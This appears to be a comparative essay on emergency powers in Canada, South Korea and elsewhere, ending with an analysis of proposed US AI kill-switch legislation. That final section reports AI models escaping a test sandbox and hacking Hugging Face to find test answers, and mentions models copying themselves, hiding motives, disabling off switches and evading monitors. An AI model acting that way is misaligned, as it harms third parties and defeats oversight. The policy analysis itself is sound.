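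The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal (Bronskill, *Supreme Court of Canada to hear federal appeal*, 2026). Written arguments may continue until May 2027, according to the court's docket for *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), so a ruling will come more than five years after the emergency.

### Stopping an emergency or judging it later

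| Who decided | Time after the declaration | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| South Korea's National Assembly | Under 3 hours | Martial law must end |
| Canada's House of Commons | 7 days | The emergency may continue |
| South Korea's Constitutional Court | 4 months | Yoon loses office |
| Canada's public inquiry | 12 months | The government met the threshold |
| South Korean trial court | 14 months | Life sentence for insurrection |
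| Canada's Federal Court | 23 months | The government did not meet the threshold |
| Canada's Federal Court of Appeal | 47 months | The government did not meet the threshold |

Canada's procedure for revoking an emergency would have been far too slow for South Korea. Twenty members of the Canadian House can force a debate on revocation, but the House has three sitting days to take up the motion and may then debate it for ten hours. By then Yoon's soldiers could have occupied the Assembly and arrested its leaders. Even the Korean vote came too late to stop soldiers from entering the national election commission, which they did within minutes of the broadcast.

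South Korea's rule that a legislative majority can end martial law would not have changed anything in Canada, because a majority of the House supported the emergency. Members could speak and vote freely, but they had only a week and had not seen the evidence about the intelligence service's assessment that later came out at the inquiry. A fast vote is good at stopping an emergency that most legislators already oppose, but it is a poor way to find out whether ministers had grounds for one with majority support.

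The inquiry and the courts could do that, but by then the accounts had been frozen and released and the protesters had left. They mainly affect the next government. A Canadian cabinet that wants to use the Act again knows it will have to hand over documents and answer questions in public, so it has a strong reason to get a written threat assessment first. The danger is that ministers will hesitate in a real emergency because they can't be sure how a court will rule four years later. The inquiry found that the 2022 declaration was justified, but two courts found that it was not. If Canadians want the Act to cover economic blockades, Parliament can change the definition, which would at least be an open decision made in calm conditions.

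Severe punishment may deter less than expected. A court sentenced Chun Doo-hwan to death in 1996 for his seizure of power, though his sentence was reduced to life on appeal and he was pardoned in 1997. Yoon, a former prosecutor, must have known this, and he declared martial law anyway. The precedent may have had more effect on the officers he relied on, who could see that they might stand trial too. The prospect of life in prison also gives a president who has already sent in the troops a reason not to back down.

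## Scholars' proposals for emergency law and what cross-country data show

South Korea's fast vote and Canada's slow court rulings are little help when a frightened public and a willing legislature approve an emergency and nobody later finds a good time to end it. American legal scholars debated that problem after the attacks of September 2001. Economists and political scientists have since collected data on hundreds of emergencies and tested some of the claims underlying that debate.

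### Ackerman's rising majorities

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman 2004) argues that most constitutions prepare for the wrong danger. Their drafters had in mind an invasion or a coup that could destroy the state, a threat that seems to justify almost any power. A terrorist attack might kill thousands of people, but the government would survive, under heavy pressure to show a terrified public that it was in control. Ackerman fears that politicians will use the panic to restrict liberty permanently.

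Bruce Ackerman would make an emergency harder to renew the longer it lasts. The executive could act alone for a week if the legislature is in session, and for two weeks at most if it is not. The emergency would then end unless a majority of legislators approved it for another two or three months. The first two-month extension after that would need 60 percent of the vote, the second 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent. Once the emergency ended, the share needed to declare a new one would fall by one step every two months, so that a government could not let an emergency lapse at 80 percent and declare another the next day with a simple majority.

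Ackerman thinks that repeated votes by simple majority would become a habit, as they largely did in France after 2015. Requiring a larger majority at each vote should also give a president reason to use his powers mildly, because he will soon need opposition votes. The governing party can't easily campaign as the nation's saviour if the emergency depends on its opponents' support. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it twice to avoid looking soft on terrorism, then vote no once the panic has faded.

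Ackerman admits that a government will want to hide its mistakes if it needs opposition votes. He would therefore give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The governing side would pick each chair from three opposition nominees. After the emergency, an inquiry with an opposition majority would report within a year. Canada's compulsory inquiry is similar, except that the government there chooses who leads it.

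### Counting the votes in a 400-seat chamber

South Africa had already adopted a simpler version. The country was under states of emergency for much of the late 1980s, during apartheid, and section 37 of its 1996 constitution limits them. A declaration expires after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, which it can do for up to three months at a time. The first extension needs a majority of all members, and each later one needs 60 percent. Section 37 also lists rights that the government must respect during an emergency, including life and human dignity, and sets out protections for detainees.

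The National Assembly has 400 seats. With every member voting, the two systems would require the following:

| Vote | Share under Ackerman's plan | Votes needed | Members who can block it | Votes needed under section 37 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | More than 50% | 201 | 200 | 201 |
| Second | 60% | 240 | 161 | 240 |
| Third | 70% | 280 | 121 | 240 |
| Fourth and later | 80% | 320 | 81 | 240 |

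The African National Congress (ANC) won 266 of these seats in 1999, so it could have renewed an emergency every three months without opposition votes. Under Ackerman's plan, it would have been 14 votes short at the third vote, about four and a half months into the emergency. Since the 2024 election, the party has held only 159 seats and would need other parties' votes even for the first extension. Section 37 therefore restrains the ANC far more than it did in 1999, although its wording is the same.

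Kenya's 2010 constitution is stricter, requiring the votes of two thirds of all members for the first extension and three quarters for any later one. Even Ackerman's proposed 80 percent threshold would not have stopped El Salvador's recent renewals.

Ackerman considered a fixed end date and rejected it. Poland's constitution limits this kind of emergency to 90 days, with one 60-day extension, regardless of circumstances. He thinks that if the danger persists on day 151, the government will be tempted to continue the emergency illegally. Requiring rising majorities for renewal allows it to continue legally when nearly everyone agrees that it is needed.

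The French votes after 2015 give a rough idea of how Ackerman's rising majorities might work. The second vote, 212 to 31, would have easily passed the 60 percent test. The third, 46 to 20 in May 2016, was 69.7 percent in favor, just short of the 70 percent Ackerman would require. The emergency would have ended that spring, and the vote after the Nice attack in July, 489 to 26, would have restored it under any of his thresholds. That is roughly what a good rule should do. But the last two extensions each won about 90 percent of the votes cast, so the rule would not have stopped them. More deputies would also have turned up in May if the vote had been close.

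Requiring a majority of all members, as South Africa does, would have changed the French results much more. Forty-six deputies, 8 percent of the chamber, approved the May extension, and the 288 who voted for the December one were one short of a majority of all 577 members. Under this rule, a government would have to bring enough supporters to the chamber for every renewal, which is harder than winning a poorly attended vote.

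Ackerman's plan is easiest to defeat if it is only an ordinary law, as it would be in the United States. He imagines a Senate vote of 75 to 25, which falls short of the required 80 percent. The 75 senators could then back a repeal of the 80 percent rule, which needs only a simple majority. He expects many of them to hesitate, because the public would see an attack on the safeguard as a sign of panic. But legislators in two countries have recently weakened safeguards through changes technical enough to avoid the alarm he counts on. French deputies suspended an awkward time limit in the same law that extended the emergency in December 2016, and the US House stopped counting calendar days in 2025 to avoid votes on tariffs.

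A constitutional rule is safer because it is harder to change. Amending section 37 of South Africa's constitution requires the votes of two thirds of the National Assembly, or 267 members, and the support of six of the nine provinces. In 1999 the African National Congress was one seat short of two thirds of the Assembly.

### Detention without suspicion

The main emergency power Ackerman would grant is detention. The authorities could hold people for 45 or 60 days without the evidence that criminal law requires, and innocent detainees would receive compensation. He expects most detainees to be innocent, but thinks mass arrests might catch a few key plotters and would calm the public.

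Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objects that this treats people as means to "a dubious public relations end". He argues that only a crude utilitarian could defend it, and that Ackerman condemned such reasoning in his earlier work. Cole also doubts that the scheme would work even on utilitarian grounds, because locking up people the police do not suspect gives the public little reason to feel safer.

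The second objection is hard to answer, because if the arrests are close to random, they reassure only people who don't know that. Ackerman's better defence is that the realistic alternative was worse. President Bush was already holding Jose Padilla, an American citizen, in a military prison as an "enemy combatant", without trial or end date. Ackerman argues that treating the struggle with terrorists as a war would let presidents do this to anyone for as long as terrorism exists, hence the title of his reply to his critics, *This Is Not a War*. Under his plan, the government would have had to charge Padilla or release him much sooner.

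His voting rules do not depend on this power, however. A legislature could require rising majorities for an emergency that lets the government close factories or ration fuel but not detain people without suspicion.

### Breaking the law in the open

Gross (2003), in *Chaos and Rules*, doubts that any emergency law can keep emergency powers apart from normal government. Officials get used to having the powers, and in Israel ministers often used emergency orders to send strikers back to work when nothing was urgent, because an order was easier than negotiating. Judges who loosen the rules for suspected terrorists also loosen them for other suspects, since many of the same constitutional protections cover both. The French powers that began in 2015 and became permanent by 2021 fit his account well.

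Gross also thinks it naive to insist that the ordinary rules will hold in every crisis, because officials who believe thousands of people are about to die will do whatever they think necessary. He therefore proposes to keep the rules intact and let an official break them, openly admit it and face the consequences.

Gross gives the example of a suspect who has planted a bomb in a crowded shopping mall and won't reveal where. He would keep the ban on torture absolute. A police officer who tortured the suspect would have committed a crime, would have to admit it publicly and might go to prison. The public would then judge the officer, directly or through its representatives. Prosecutors could decline to bring charges, a jury could acquit, a president could pardon, or the legislature could pass an act of indemnity. Because officers could not know the outcome in advance, Gross expects them to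 resort to torture only in the gravest cases.

Part of this has a precedent. In 1799, during an undeclared naval war with France, Captain George Little of the USS *Boston* seized a Danish ship sailing from a French port. Congress had authorised the navy to stop only ships sailing to French ports. In 1804 the Supreme Court held Little personally liable for damages, and in 1807 Congress paid them for him. The law stayed as it was, and Little did not go bankrupt. But he was following President Adams's orders, which went further than the statute, so the case is a better example of approval afterwards than of an official knowingly breaking the law.

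Gross worries less about the precedent set by a well-meant illegal act, which was Machiavelli's concern, than about the precedent a court sets by declaring such an act legal. Vladeck, an American legal scholar, makes a similar point about the wartime treatment of Japanese Americans. He argues that the Supreme Court did a separate and worse harm to the rule of law by finding a constitutional justification for that treatment. He writes that a driver who runs a red light to get a relative to hospital may have a good reason but still deserves the ticket.

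Ackerman warns that under Gross's plan, officials who have treated breaking the law as a virtue during a panic might stir up more panic and keep breaking it. Voters do not reliably punish such leaders. Indira Gandhi and Bukele both won elections after their allies had bent the rules in their favour, and under Gross's test re-election can count as public approval. Gross's plan also depends on officials admitting that they broke the law, but leaders who declare emergencies nearly always insist that they are acting legally, as Yoon did.

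Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, oppose both Ackerman's separate emergency regime and Gross's proposal to step outside the law. They open by criticising talk of "leaving the Constitution behind" in times of peril, or of protecting it from distortion by not applying it. In their view, a government must always justify itself under the same constitution, and no declaration suspends the ordinary rules. Ackerman's best answer is *Korematsu*, which Justice Hugo Black, a famous defender of civil liberties, wrote under the ordinary Constitution and which the Court did not repudiate until 2018.

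### Posner and Vermeule on politics as the real restraint

Posner and Vermeule, in *Crisis Governance in the Administrative State*, think that all these designs expect too much of law. Their 2009 paper compares the American responses to the September 2001 attacks and the 2008 financial crisis. In both cases, something dramatic and visible happened, few people understood the threat, and experts disagreed about what to do. Legislators and judges were aware that they knew little. The public wanted immediate action, so Congress gave the executive large new powers and hoped it would use them well.

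The two scholars borrow part of this account from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who wrote about emergency rule in the Weimar Republic and joined the Nazi Party in 1933. They set aside much of his philosophy but keep his claim that legislatures and courts "come too late" to a crisis. In September 2008 the Treasury asked for authority to spend $700 billion on troubled mortgage assets, with no court review. The House rejected the bill, share prices plunged, and Congress passed a revised version within two weeks of the original request. The revision added some oversight and court review but gave the Treasury more power than it had first asked for.

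The courts acted no faster after September 2001. The Supreme Court decided its first major case on President Bush's counterterrorism powers in 2004 and ruled against him more firmly in 2006 and 2008. Posner and Vermeule point out that even those rulings only required more legal process and did not order anyone's release.

They still see limits on presidential power. Bush claimed far more power in 2001 than in 2008, and they attribute much of the difference to his loss of popularity and credibility after the Iraq war and Hurricane Katrina. *The Executive Unbound* (2011) generalises the point, arguing that "political legitimacy" restrains a president more than legality does, as the University of Chicago Magazine explains. The law still has some effect, because voters who dislike a policy will dislike it more if it is illegal. According to a review in Law & Liberty, the book even describes the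 modern executive as more constrained in some ways than ever before, through elections and public opinion.

*The Executive Unbound, revisited* lists a dozen later presidential actions to support its argument, including military action in Libya and broad immigration policies that Congress had refused to enact. But a list of limits that presidents evaded cannot show how often limits worked. One item counts partly against the argument, because the Supreme Court rejected the particular recess appointments the president had made.

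Trump's emergency tariffs of 2025 are harder for Posner and Vermeule's theory to explain, because a court ruling ended them after political pressure had failed. They could fairly reply that tariffs under other laws soon replaced the emergency ones.

Their account is most convincing for the first weeks of a crisis, when Ackerman also expects the legislature to approve almost anything. He agrees that a president can find lawyers to stretch any definition of an emergency, but he disagrees with them about what happens later. The courts grew more confident after 2004, as the threat faded, which supports Ackerman's view that people who could not refuse at first may refuse when asked again.

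### Do emergency powers save lives?

In *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions*, Bjørnskov and Voigt present an index for comparing how much power emergency constitutions give governments. The index is the sum of scores for six central features. They also sort the world's emergency constitutions into six types.

Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), in *Emergencies*, asked whether emergency provisions help governments cope with disasters. They compared the number of people killed in natural disasters, allowing for each disaster's severity. More people died where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages. This surprised them, and they thought the most likely explanation was that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power, as Trujillo did after the hurricane of 1930.

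They also found that basic rights suffered more where an emergency was easier to declare. Autocracies did particularly badly on political freedoms after a disaster. Presidential democracies saved more lives than parliamentary ones.

Natural disasters make a better test than riots or coups, because a president cannot cause an earthquake. But constitutions are not randomly assigned to countries. A poor country with weak building rules and few hospitals may also have a constitution that favours its president, and more people would die there regardless of its emergency clause. The result does not support the idea that stronger emergency powers save lives, and it is only weak evidence that they cause deaths.

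In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali studied whether governments obey their own emergency rules. They classed 115 of 853 declarations, about 13 percent, as unlawful. Autocracies broke the rules more often than democracies, and governments broke them more often after political turmoil than after natural disasters.

The three researchers also examined 97 emergencies declared over domestic events. Unlawful ones were more likely in countries that were in recession, had two legislative chambers or had constitutions allowing emergencies on more grounds. The last result is odd, because more permitted grounds should make it easier to stay within the law. Perhaps countries with a long history of emergencies write longer lists. A second chamber may add a step that a hurried government can skip. Ninety-seven cases are too few for drafters of a law to rely heavily on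 either of these last two patterns.

A low rate of unlawful declarations is not very reassuring, since Hungary and El Salvador extended their long emergencies through the required votes.

### Do emergencies weaken democracies?

In the most direct test, *When Democracy has a Fever*, Lührmann and Rooney (2019) studied 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 59 percent more likely to erode under a state of emergency. Erosion here means a decline in democratic attributes, such as free elections and a free press. In a revised version, *Autocratization by Decree*, the estimate rose to 75 percent for the same number of countries. Both versions found that erosion was more likely under a state of emergency, but the difference between the estimates is a reason not to rely on either figure.

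These percentages are also relative increases, so the absolute increase in risk may be small. If a democracy had a 4 percent chance of declining in a given year, a 59 percent increase would raise it to about 6.4 percent.

The main difficulty is that troubled countries declare more emergencies. Suppose there are 100 democracies, 20 of them in serious trouble. The troubled ones have a 20 percent chance of declining, the calm ones have a 5 percent chance, and emergencies have no effect. If ten troubled countries and ten calm ones declare an emergency, on average 12.5 percent of the countries with emergencies will decline, against about 6.9 percent of the rest. Democracies under an emergency would look about 80 percent more likely to decline, but only because more of them were already in trouble.

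Researchers can adjust for troubles they can measure, such as a recession or a war, but a leader's intentions are harder to measure. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency as one step in the plan, and might find another way if that option were unavailable. Lührmann and Rooney acknowledge part of this problem in their title, which compares an emergency to a fever that may be a symptom of an ill democracy and may also make the illness worse.

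Other explanations could produce the same pattern. *Terrorism and Democratic Recession* considers three ways terrorist attacks might damage a democracy: emergency powers, the growth of a repressive security apparatus, and populist politics. It tentatively finds the last two more important. If so, an emergency with a strict end date could expire on time while the security apparatus and populist politics remained. Peltz's conference paper, *The abuse of emergency provisions*, asks how and under which conditions emergencies lead to democratic decline, which is a more useful question for drafters than whether emergencies are harmful on average.

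Researchers also disagree about which countries declared emergencies. One earlier dataset listed 35 that did so between 1996 and 2004, while Bjørnskov and Voigt, in a draft of their research, found 49 for the same period. A gap that large makes any estimate of the effects of emergencies unreliable. Errors may be worst for short or local emergencies, which are also the most likely to end harmlessly. Missing those would make emergencies look more dangerous than they are.

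### Covid and emergencies that nobody declared

Covid reached most countries within a few months, which might make their responses easier to compare. In one group of 74 countries, 41 had declared an emergency or used emergency powers by April 2020. But a declaration was a poor measure of what a government did. Britain, for example, locked people down under a public health act without declaring an emergency.

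South Africa similarly avoided using section 37 of its constitution. Its government declared a "state of disaster" under a 2002 law, which let a minister extend it month by month without a vote in parliament. It lasted from March 2020 to April 2022 and included curfews and bans on selling alcohol and tobacco. Section 37 would have required the support of 60 percent of the National Assembly from the second extension onwards. The state of disaster left more of the constitution in force, since it could not suspend rights as a state of emergency can. But a dataset that counts only constitutional emergencies would still group South Africa with countries that imposed no restrictions.

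Research from 2026 has returned to individual countries. That March, the Israel Democracy Institute published Dagan and Benvenisty's *Autocratization and States of Emergency*, a comparative report in Hebrew. The report describes how India's government under Prime Minister Narendra Modi combined emergency measures with a constitutional change in 2018 and 2019 to end the autonomy of Jammu and Kashmir. It also describes many presidential orders there that together amounted to undeclared rule by decree, and harsh counterterrorism laws that did not require an emergency.

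Countries chosen for study because their democracies declined can show how governments use emergency powers, but not how often those powers do lasting harm. The Indian case does show a bias opposite to the one caused by the missing short emergencies. If a government weakens democracy through ordinary decrees and security laws, a statistical study will count the decline under "no emergency", making declared emergencies look safer by comparison.

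## Proposed laws to shut down AI systems in an emergency

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped from a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be sealed off from outside systems, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was evaluating their hacking skills with a test that it said "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* explains that the models were looking for the answers to the test when they broke into Hugging Face. They used stolen login details and a chain of software flaws. Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* reports that at least one of the flaws was a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about.

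OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July. GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models involved, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), and OpenAI had not yet released at least one of them. The company apologised, and FindLaw reports that its "primary lesson" was that security and safety work must keep pace with what the models can do.

Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the House. It would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to switch off their systems, and it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. The power would be pre-authorised, but the Secretary could use it without the president declaring a national emergency, so the National Emergencies Act, with its yearly renewals and votes in Congress,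 would not apply.

### Which companies the bill covers

The bill applies to a company that runs a powerful AI system, or a product built on one, and offers it to others online. The company must also have earned at least $500 million from that technology in the previous calendar year. A system counts as powerful if the computing used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at American cloud prices. A lawyer told TechTarget that few companies will reach the revenue threshold, so ordinary businesses that use AI should have little to worry about.

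Under a literal reading of the revenue test, the bill might not cover a company's newest and most capable model until the January after its release. A model released in July, for example, would have earned nothing in the previous calendar year. The drafters probably meant to count revenue from all of a company's AI products, but the text refers to revenue from "such technology", and it is unclear whether that includes earnings from older models.

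The Secretary could fix this without going back to Congress. Within 90 days of enactment, and every year after that, the Secretary must update by rule the definitions of which companies and systems the bill covers. There is a practical case for this, because computing gets cheaper and a fixed cost threshold would miss a growing number of capable systems. But the figures Congress votes on might last only three months. The Secretary must consider the burden on small businesses, the needs of national security, how developers share their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and any other factor "the Secretary determines relevant". The only firm limit is an exemption for companies that offer a system solely for personal, academic or non-commercial use.

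### What counts as an incident

The trigger for a shutdown order is a "covered incident", which can be any of these:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one;
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hiding a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
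- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Lieu's press release, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), describes a power over AI systems "that can cause catastrophic harm". *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters article, similarly describes models that put human life or the economy at risk. The bill's text is much broader than either description, because only its test of deaths and damage requires any harm. One of its examples of lost control is a system that changes "operational rules or safety restrictions" without permission. An AI office assistant that raised its own spending limit to finish booking a trip would seem to count as lost control.

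The Secretary's response would have to be proportionate, so nobody could lawfully shut down a company's entire service over a travel booking. Still, current AI systems misbehave often enough that an official looking for a covered incident could probably find one. President Yoon's claim in 2024 was easy to recognise as false because Article 77 of South Korea's constitution allows martial law only in a war or something close to it, but a claim that some AI system had pursued an unintended goal would usually be true.

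The trigger is also too narrow for one of the worst cases, because the Secretary can act only after deciding that a covered incident "has occurred". Suppose a company releases a model, and a week later researchers find that it will give anyone working instructions for a deadly virus. Nobody has died yet, and the model is only answering users' questions, without concealing anything or pursuing a goal of its own. None of the four descriptions clearly fits, so the Secretary might have to wait until ten people had died.

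The drafters could solve both problems by tying the trigger to danger and excluding harmless disobedience. The FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill from Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), comes closer to this. Its emergency authority requires a "catastrophic risk", which starts at 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. Officials would then have to argue about how likely a disaster is, which is harder to prove than an event that has already happened.

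### Would the bill have covered the Hugging Face attack?

Under the Kill Switch Act, an event counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast points out that the attack on Hugging Face began inside a test.

OpenAI could argue that everything its models did, including the break-in, was an attempt to pass that test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and that the models had left theirs. That is the more natural reading, and Congress is unlikely to want to excuse an attack on a real company because it started as an exercise. But OpenAI's lawyers would have a respectable case, because the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require it to be controlled.

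The bill may also fail to cover unreleased models, because a company comes under it by offering a system to others and earning money from it. If a model escapes from a laboratory before any customer has used it, the company may not be a "covered entity" for that model. Laboratories usually test their most capable models before releasing them, so this gap could matter more than the wording about tests.

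The sponsors say their bill addresses the problems the incident caused. Yet the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI disclosed the attack, and the version introduced on 23 July kept the testing exclusion. The drafters may not have thought of a test that would affect the world outside it. The exclusion has a sensible purpose. Safety researchers try to make models lie and resist shutdown so that they can correct the behaviour, and a company would do less of this research if every success had to be reported to the government and could lead to a shutdown order.

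A narrower exclusion would keep that benefit by protecting only what stays inside the test environment. The FRONTIER Act seems to work this way. According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a "loss of control" is a reportable incident, and the exception for designed evaluations appears to apply only to models that deceive their developers. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes a risk in requiring companies to report every escape. A company can reduce the number of reported escapes by training a model not to attempt them, or by accidentally training it to attempt them only when nobody is watching, and the reports would look the same in both cases.

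### What the Secretary could order

The Secretary would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which is part of Homeland Security. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence but would not need their agreement. The president can dismiss all of these officials.

An order can require a company to stop running a system, cut off everyone who uses it or shut it down. It can also require the company to suspend a single account, user or "use pattern" that the company or the Secretary thinks might lead to a covered incident, a crime or a breach of the company's terms of service. This could be the mildest option, because it would let officials stop one dangerous customer without affecting others, but it may also be the easiest to abuse. After any covered incident, a Secretary could order the company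 to cut off a newspaper or a campaign group for breaching the terms of service, and would only have to argue that this was a proportionate response.

The company must preserve the model's weights and its operating records, warn users where it can, and confirm that it has obeyed. Homeland Security then checks by audit or inspection. The company can challenge the order, though the timetable favours the government. Suppose the Secretary orders a company to switch off its main model at noon on 1 March:

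| Deadline | What can happen |
| --- | --- |
| Noon on 3 March | Last moment for the company to ask the Secretary to reconsider; the model stays off meanwhile |
| 8 March | Last day for the Secretary to decide; silence counts as a refusal |
| 30 April | Last day for the company to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order |
| None | The court's decision |

The bill treats an unanswered appeal as refused, which stops the Secretary from leaving the company waiting but also lets the Secretary reject an appeal without giving reasons or even reading it. The company can skip this procedure and go to court on the first day. The court could probably pause the order while it considered the case, as federal appeals courts usually can with agency decisions, and nothing in the bill removes that power.

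A company that refused to obey could be fined up to $20 million a day after notice and a hearing. At the maximum rate, 25 days of fines would total $500 million, as much as the smallest company under the bill earns from its AI in a year. For other violations, such as failing to build a shutdown mechanism, the maximum would be $2 million a day.

### No end date and no vote

A shutdown order under the bill has no expiry date and continues until the Secretary withdraws it or a court overturns it. Congress gets a report on the incident and the reasons for the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and gives Congress no vote. If members wanted to end an order that the president supported, they would have to pass a new law over his veto, without the fast-track procedure that let Senator Kaine force votes on the tariff emergencies.

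A fair argument against automatic expiry is that when a shutdown order lapses after 30 days, a company can restart a model that tried to disable its own off switch and is no safer than before. The lapse of a temporary tariff just means that importers pay less. Members of Congress are also badly placed to judge whether one company's software is safe, and a vote about a single company would invite lobbying from that company and its competitors.

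These are good reasons to prefer a judge to a congressional vote, but they do not justify an order that can last indefinitely. When an American federal judge issues an emergency order without hearing the other side, it can usually last only 14 days, with one extension of the same length for good cause. Congress could borrow this rule and let a shutdown order lapse after two weeks unless the Secretary showed a court that the danger continued. This would put the burden on the government, whereas under the bill the company has to sue.

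The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) makes a similar proposal in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026), which would give the government a residual emergency authority for imminent threats that existing standards do not cover, "subject to prompt judicial review". ARI's president, Brad Carson, has nevertheless endorsed the Kill Switch Act, which lets a company go to court promptly but does not require the court to decide promptly.

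Only the company can use the bill's appeal procedure, not a hospital or software firm that loses a service it depends on. The company may decide not to fight a government that is also its customer and regulator. Outsiders would also find it hard to judge whether an order was justified, because the bill exempts the non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests, and the audit covers only whether the company obeyed. The bill doesn't require anyone to investigate afterwards whether the Secretary was right, whereas Canada requires such an inquiry after every use of its Emergencies Act. The bill also has no sunset clause, so Congress would never have to review it.

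The sponsors' best argument is that officials will act in a crisis with or without a suitable law. Earlier in 2026, according to Lieu's press release, the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law" to shut down two models made by Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors. A dedicated law would at least name the official responsible and give the company a route to court. This argument, which is close to Machiavelli's case for the dictatorship, is persuasive but incomplete. The bill would leave the export law in place, so officials could still use it. British ministers had a similar choice in 2020 between a strict emergency Act and a looser public health Act, and they chose the looser one.

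### What a kill switch can reach

An AI system can have several kill switches, because different companies can each stop part of it. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University sort the possible switches by level, from chips and power supplies through network connections to the software that lets a model act. Someone different may control the switch at each level, and it is often not the company that built the model.

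At every level there are also narrow and broad ways to intervene. A network operator can block one internet address or disconnect a large group of them, and a data centre can unplug one chip or the whole building. Broader actions do more damage to people who had nothing to do with the incident. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer can often block that customer's access. Stopping an AI agent that has escaped without its developer noticing is much harder, and may require companies that have never worked together to take several broad measures at once.

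The Kill Switch Act would work much better against the criminal customer than against the escaped agent. The Secretary can give orders only to the "covered entity at issue", which will normally be the company that runs the AI service. If the agent had copied itself to rented servers, the bill might not cover the cloud company that owned them. Semafor notes that AI models have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable an off switch. Researchers mostly observed this in controlled tests, so it is unclear how well a model could do these things outside a test.

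Feldgoise and colleagues also want officials to work out where an incident is coming from, which switch would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that switch and how to reach them. A government that first asks these questions during an emergency will probably act too slowly or choose a broad measure because it is the only one officials understand.

The bill addresses harm to bystanders at the wrong stage. When writing the rules on what shutdown mechanisms companies must have, the Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and can plan for moving users to a backup or an earlier version of the model. But a shutdown order only has to be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill does not require the Secretary to weigh the order's effect on a power company or an emergency call centre that relies on the same model.

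TJ Marlin, whose company Guardrail Technologies sells AI security products, supports such a law in principle but told Computer Weekly that detection is "the real bottleneck", because nobody can shut down something they have not noticed. The bill gives companies 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it, which is a long time when software can break into another company's systems unaided. Marlin also worries about false alarms and about criminals stealing the switch or faking an official order. People who want to do harm could also use open models or foreign copies that no American order can reach.

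Despite these objections, a shutdown power would still have some use, because most people use the strongest models through services run by a few companies, which can turn those services off. The power would work best against a model that misbehaves while its developer still controls it, but that is also when the developer is most likely to act without an order.

### The competing proposals

By late November 2026 the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the new members took their seats in January, and his election as chair of the House Democratic caucus on 18 November had strengthened his position. His press release cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86 percent of voters supported requiring developers to keep a working shutdown capability. That figure does not measure support for the other half of the bill,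 which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security decide when to use it.

Several other proposals would let a government stop an AI system. Feldgoise and colleagues' list of recent kill-switch legislation includes a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a House bill from Thomas Kean, a New Jersey Republican. The table compares the Kill Switch Act with four proposals that take different approaches.

| | Trigger | Who decides | How long it lasts | Review | Status |
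| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | Secretary of Homeland Security | No limit | The Secretary, then a federal appeals court | In a House committee, November 2026 |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government judges a model unsafe to release | Federal government; agency not reported | Not reported | Federal court | Under negotiation, September 2026 |
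| SAFE AI Act | "Serious and immediate danger" | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | "Due process", without details | Outline, 19 November 2026 |
| California's recommendations | An emergency in which the company refuses to act | State officials | Not in the announcement | Not in the announcement | Report, 18 November 2026; needs a new law |
| British amendment | "Catastrophic risk" to essential services, national security or life | Secretary of State | Until monitoring and mitigation are in place | High Court | Bill still in Parliament, July 2026 |

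None of the terms published so far includes a fixed end date or a vote of the legislature.

#### Congress

The Senate draft would let the government stop a company from releasing certain advanced models, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). John Thune, the Republican majority leader, was negotiating the draft with Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Blocking a release disrupts far fewer people than a shutdown because nobody depends on the model yet. But it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, since at least one of the models involved had not yet been released.

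Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, released the outline of the SAFE AI Act. Jacobs promises "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This trigger would cover the virus instructions that the Kill Switch Act seems to miss, because officials would not have to wait for an incident. It would also leave more to their judgment, so it would matter even more who decides and who reviews the decision.

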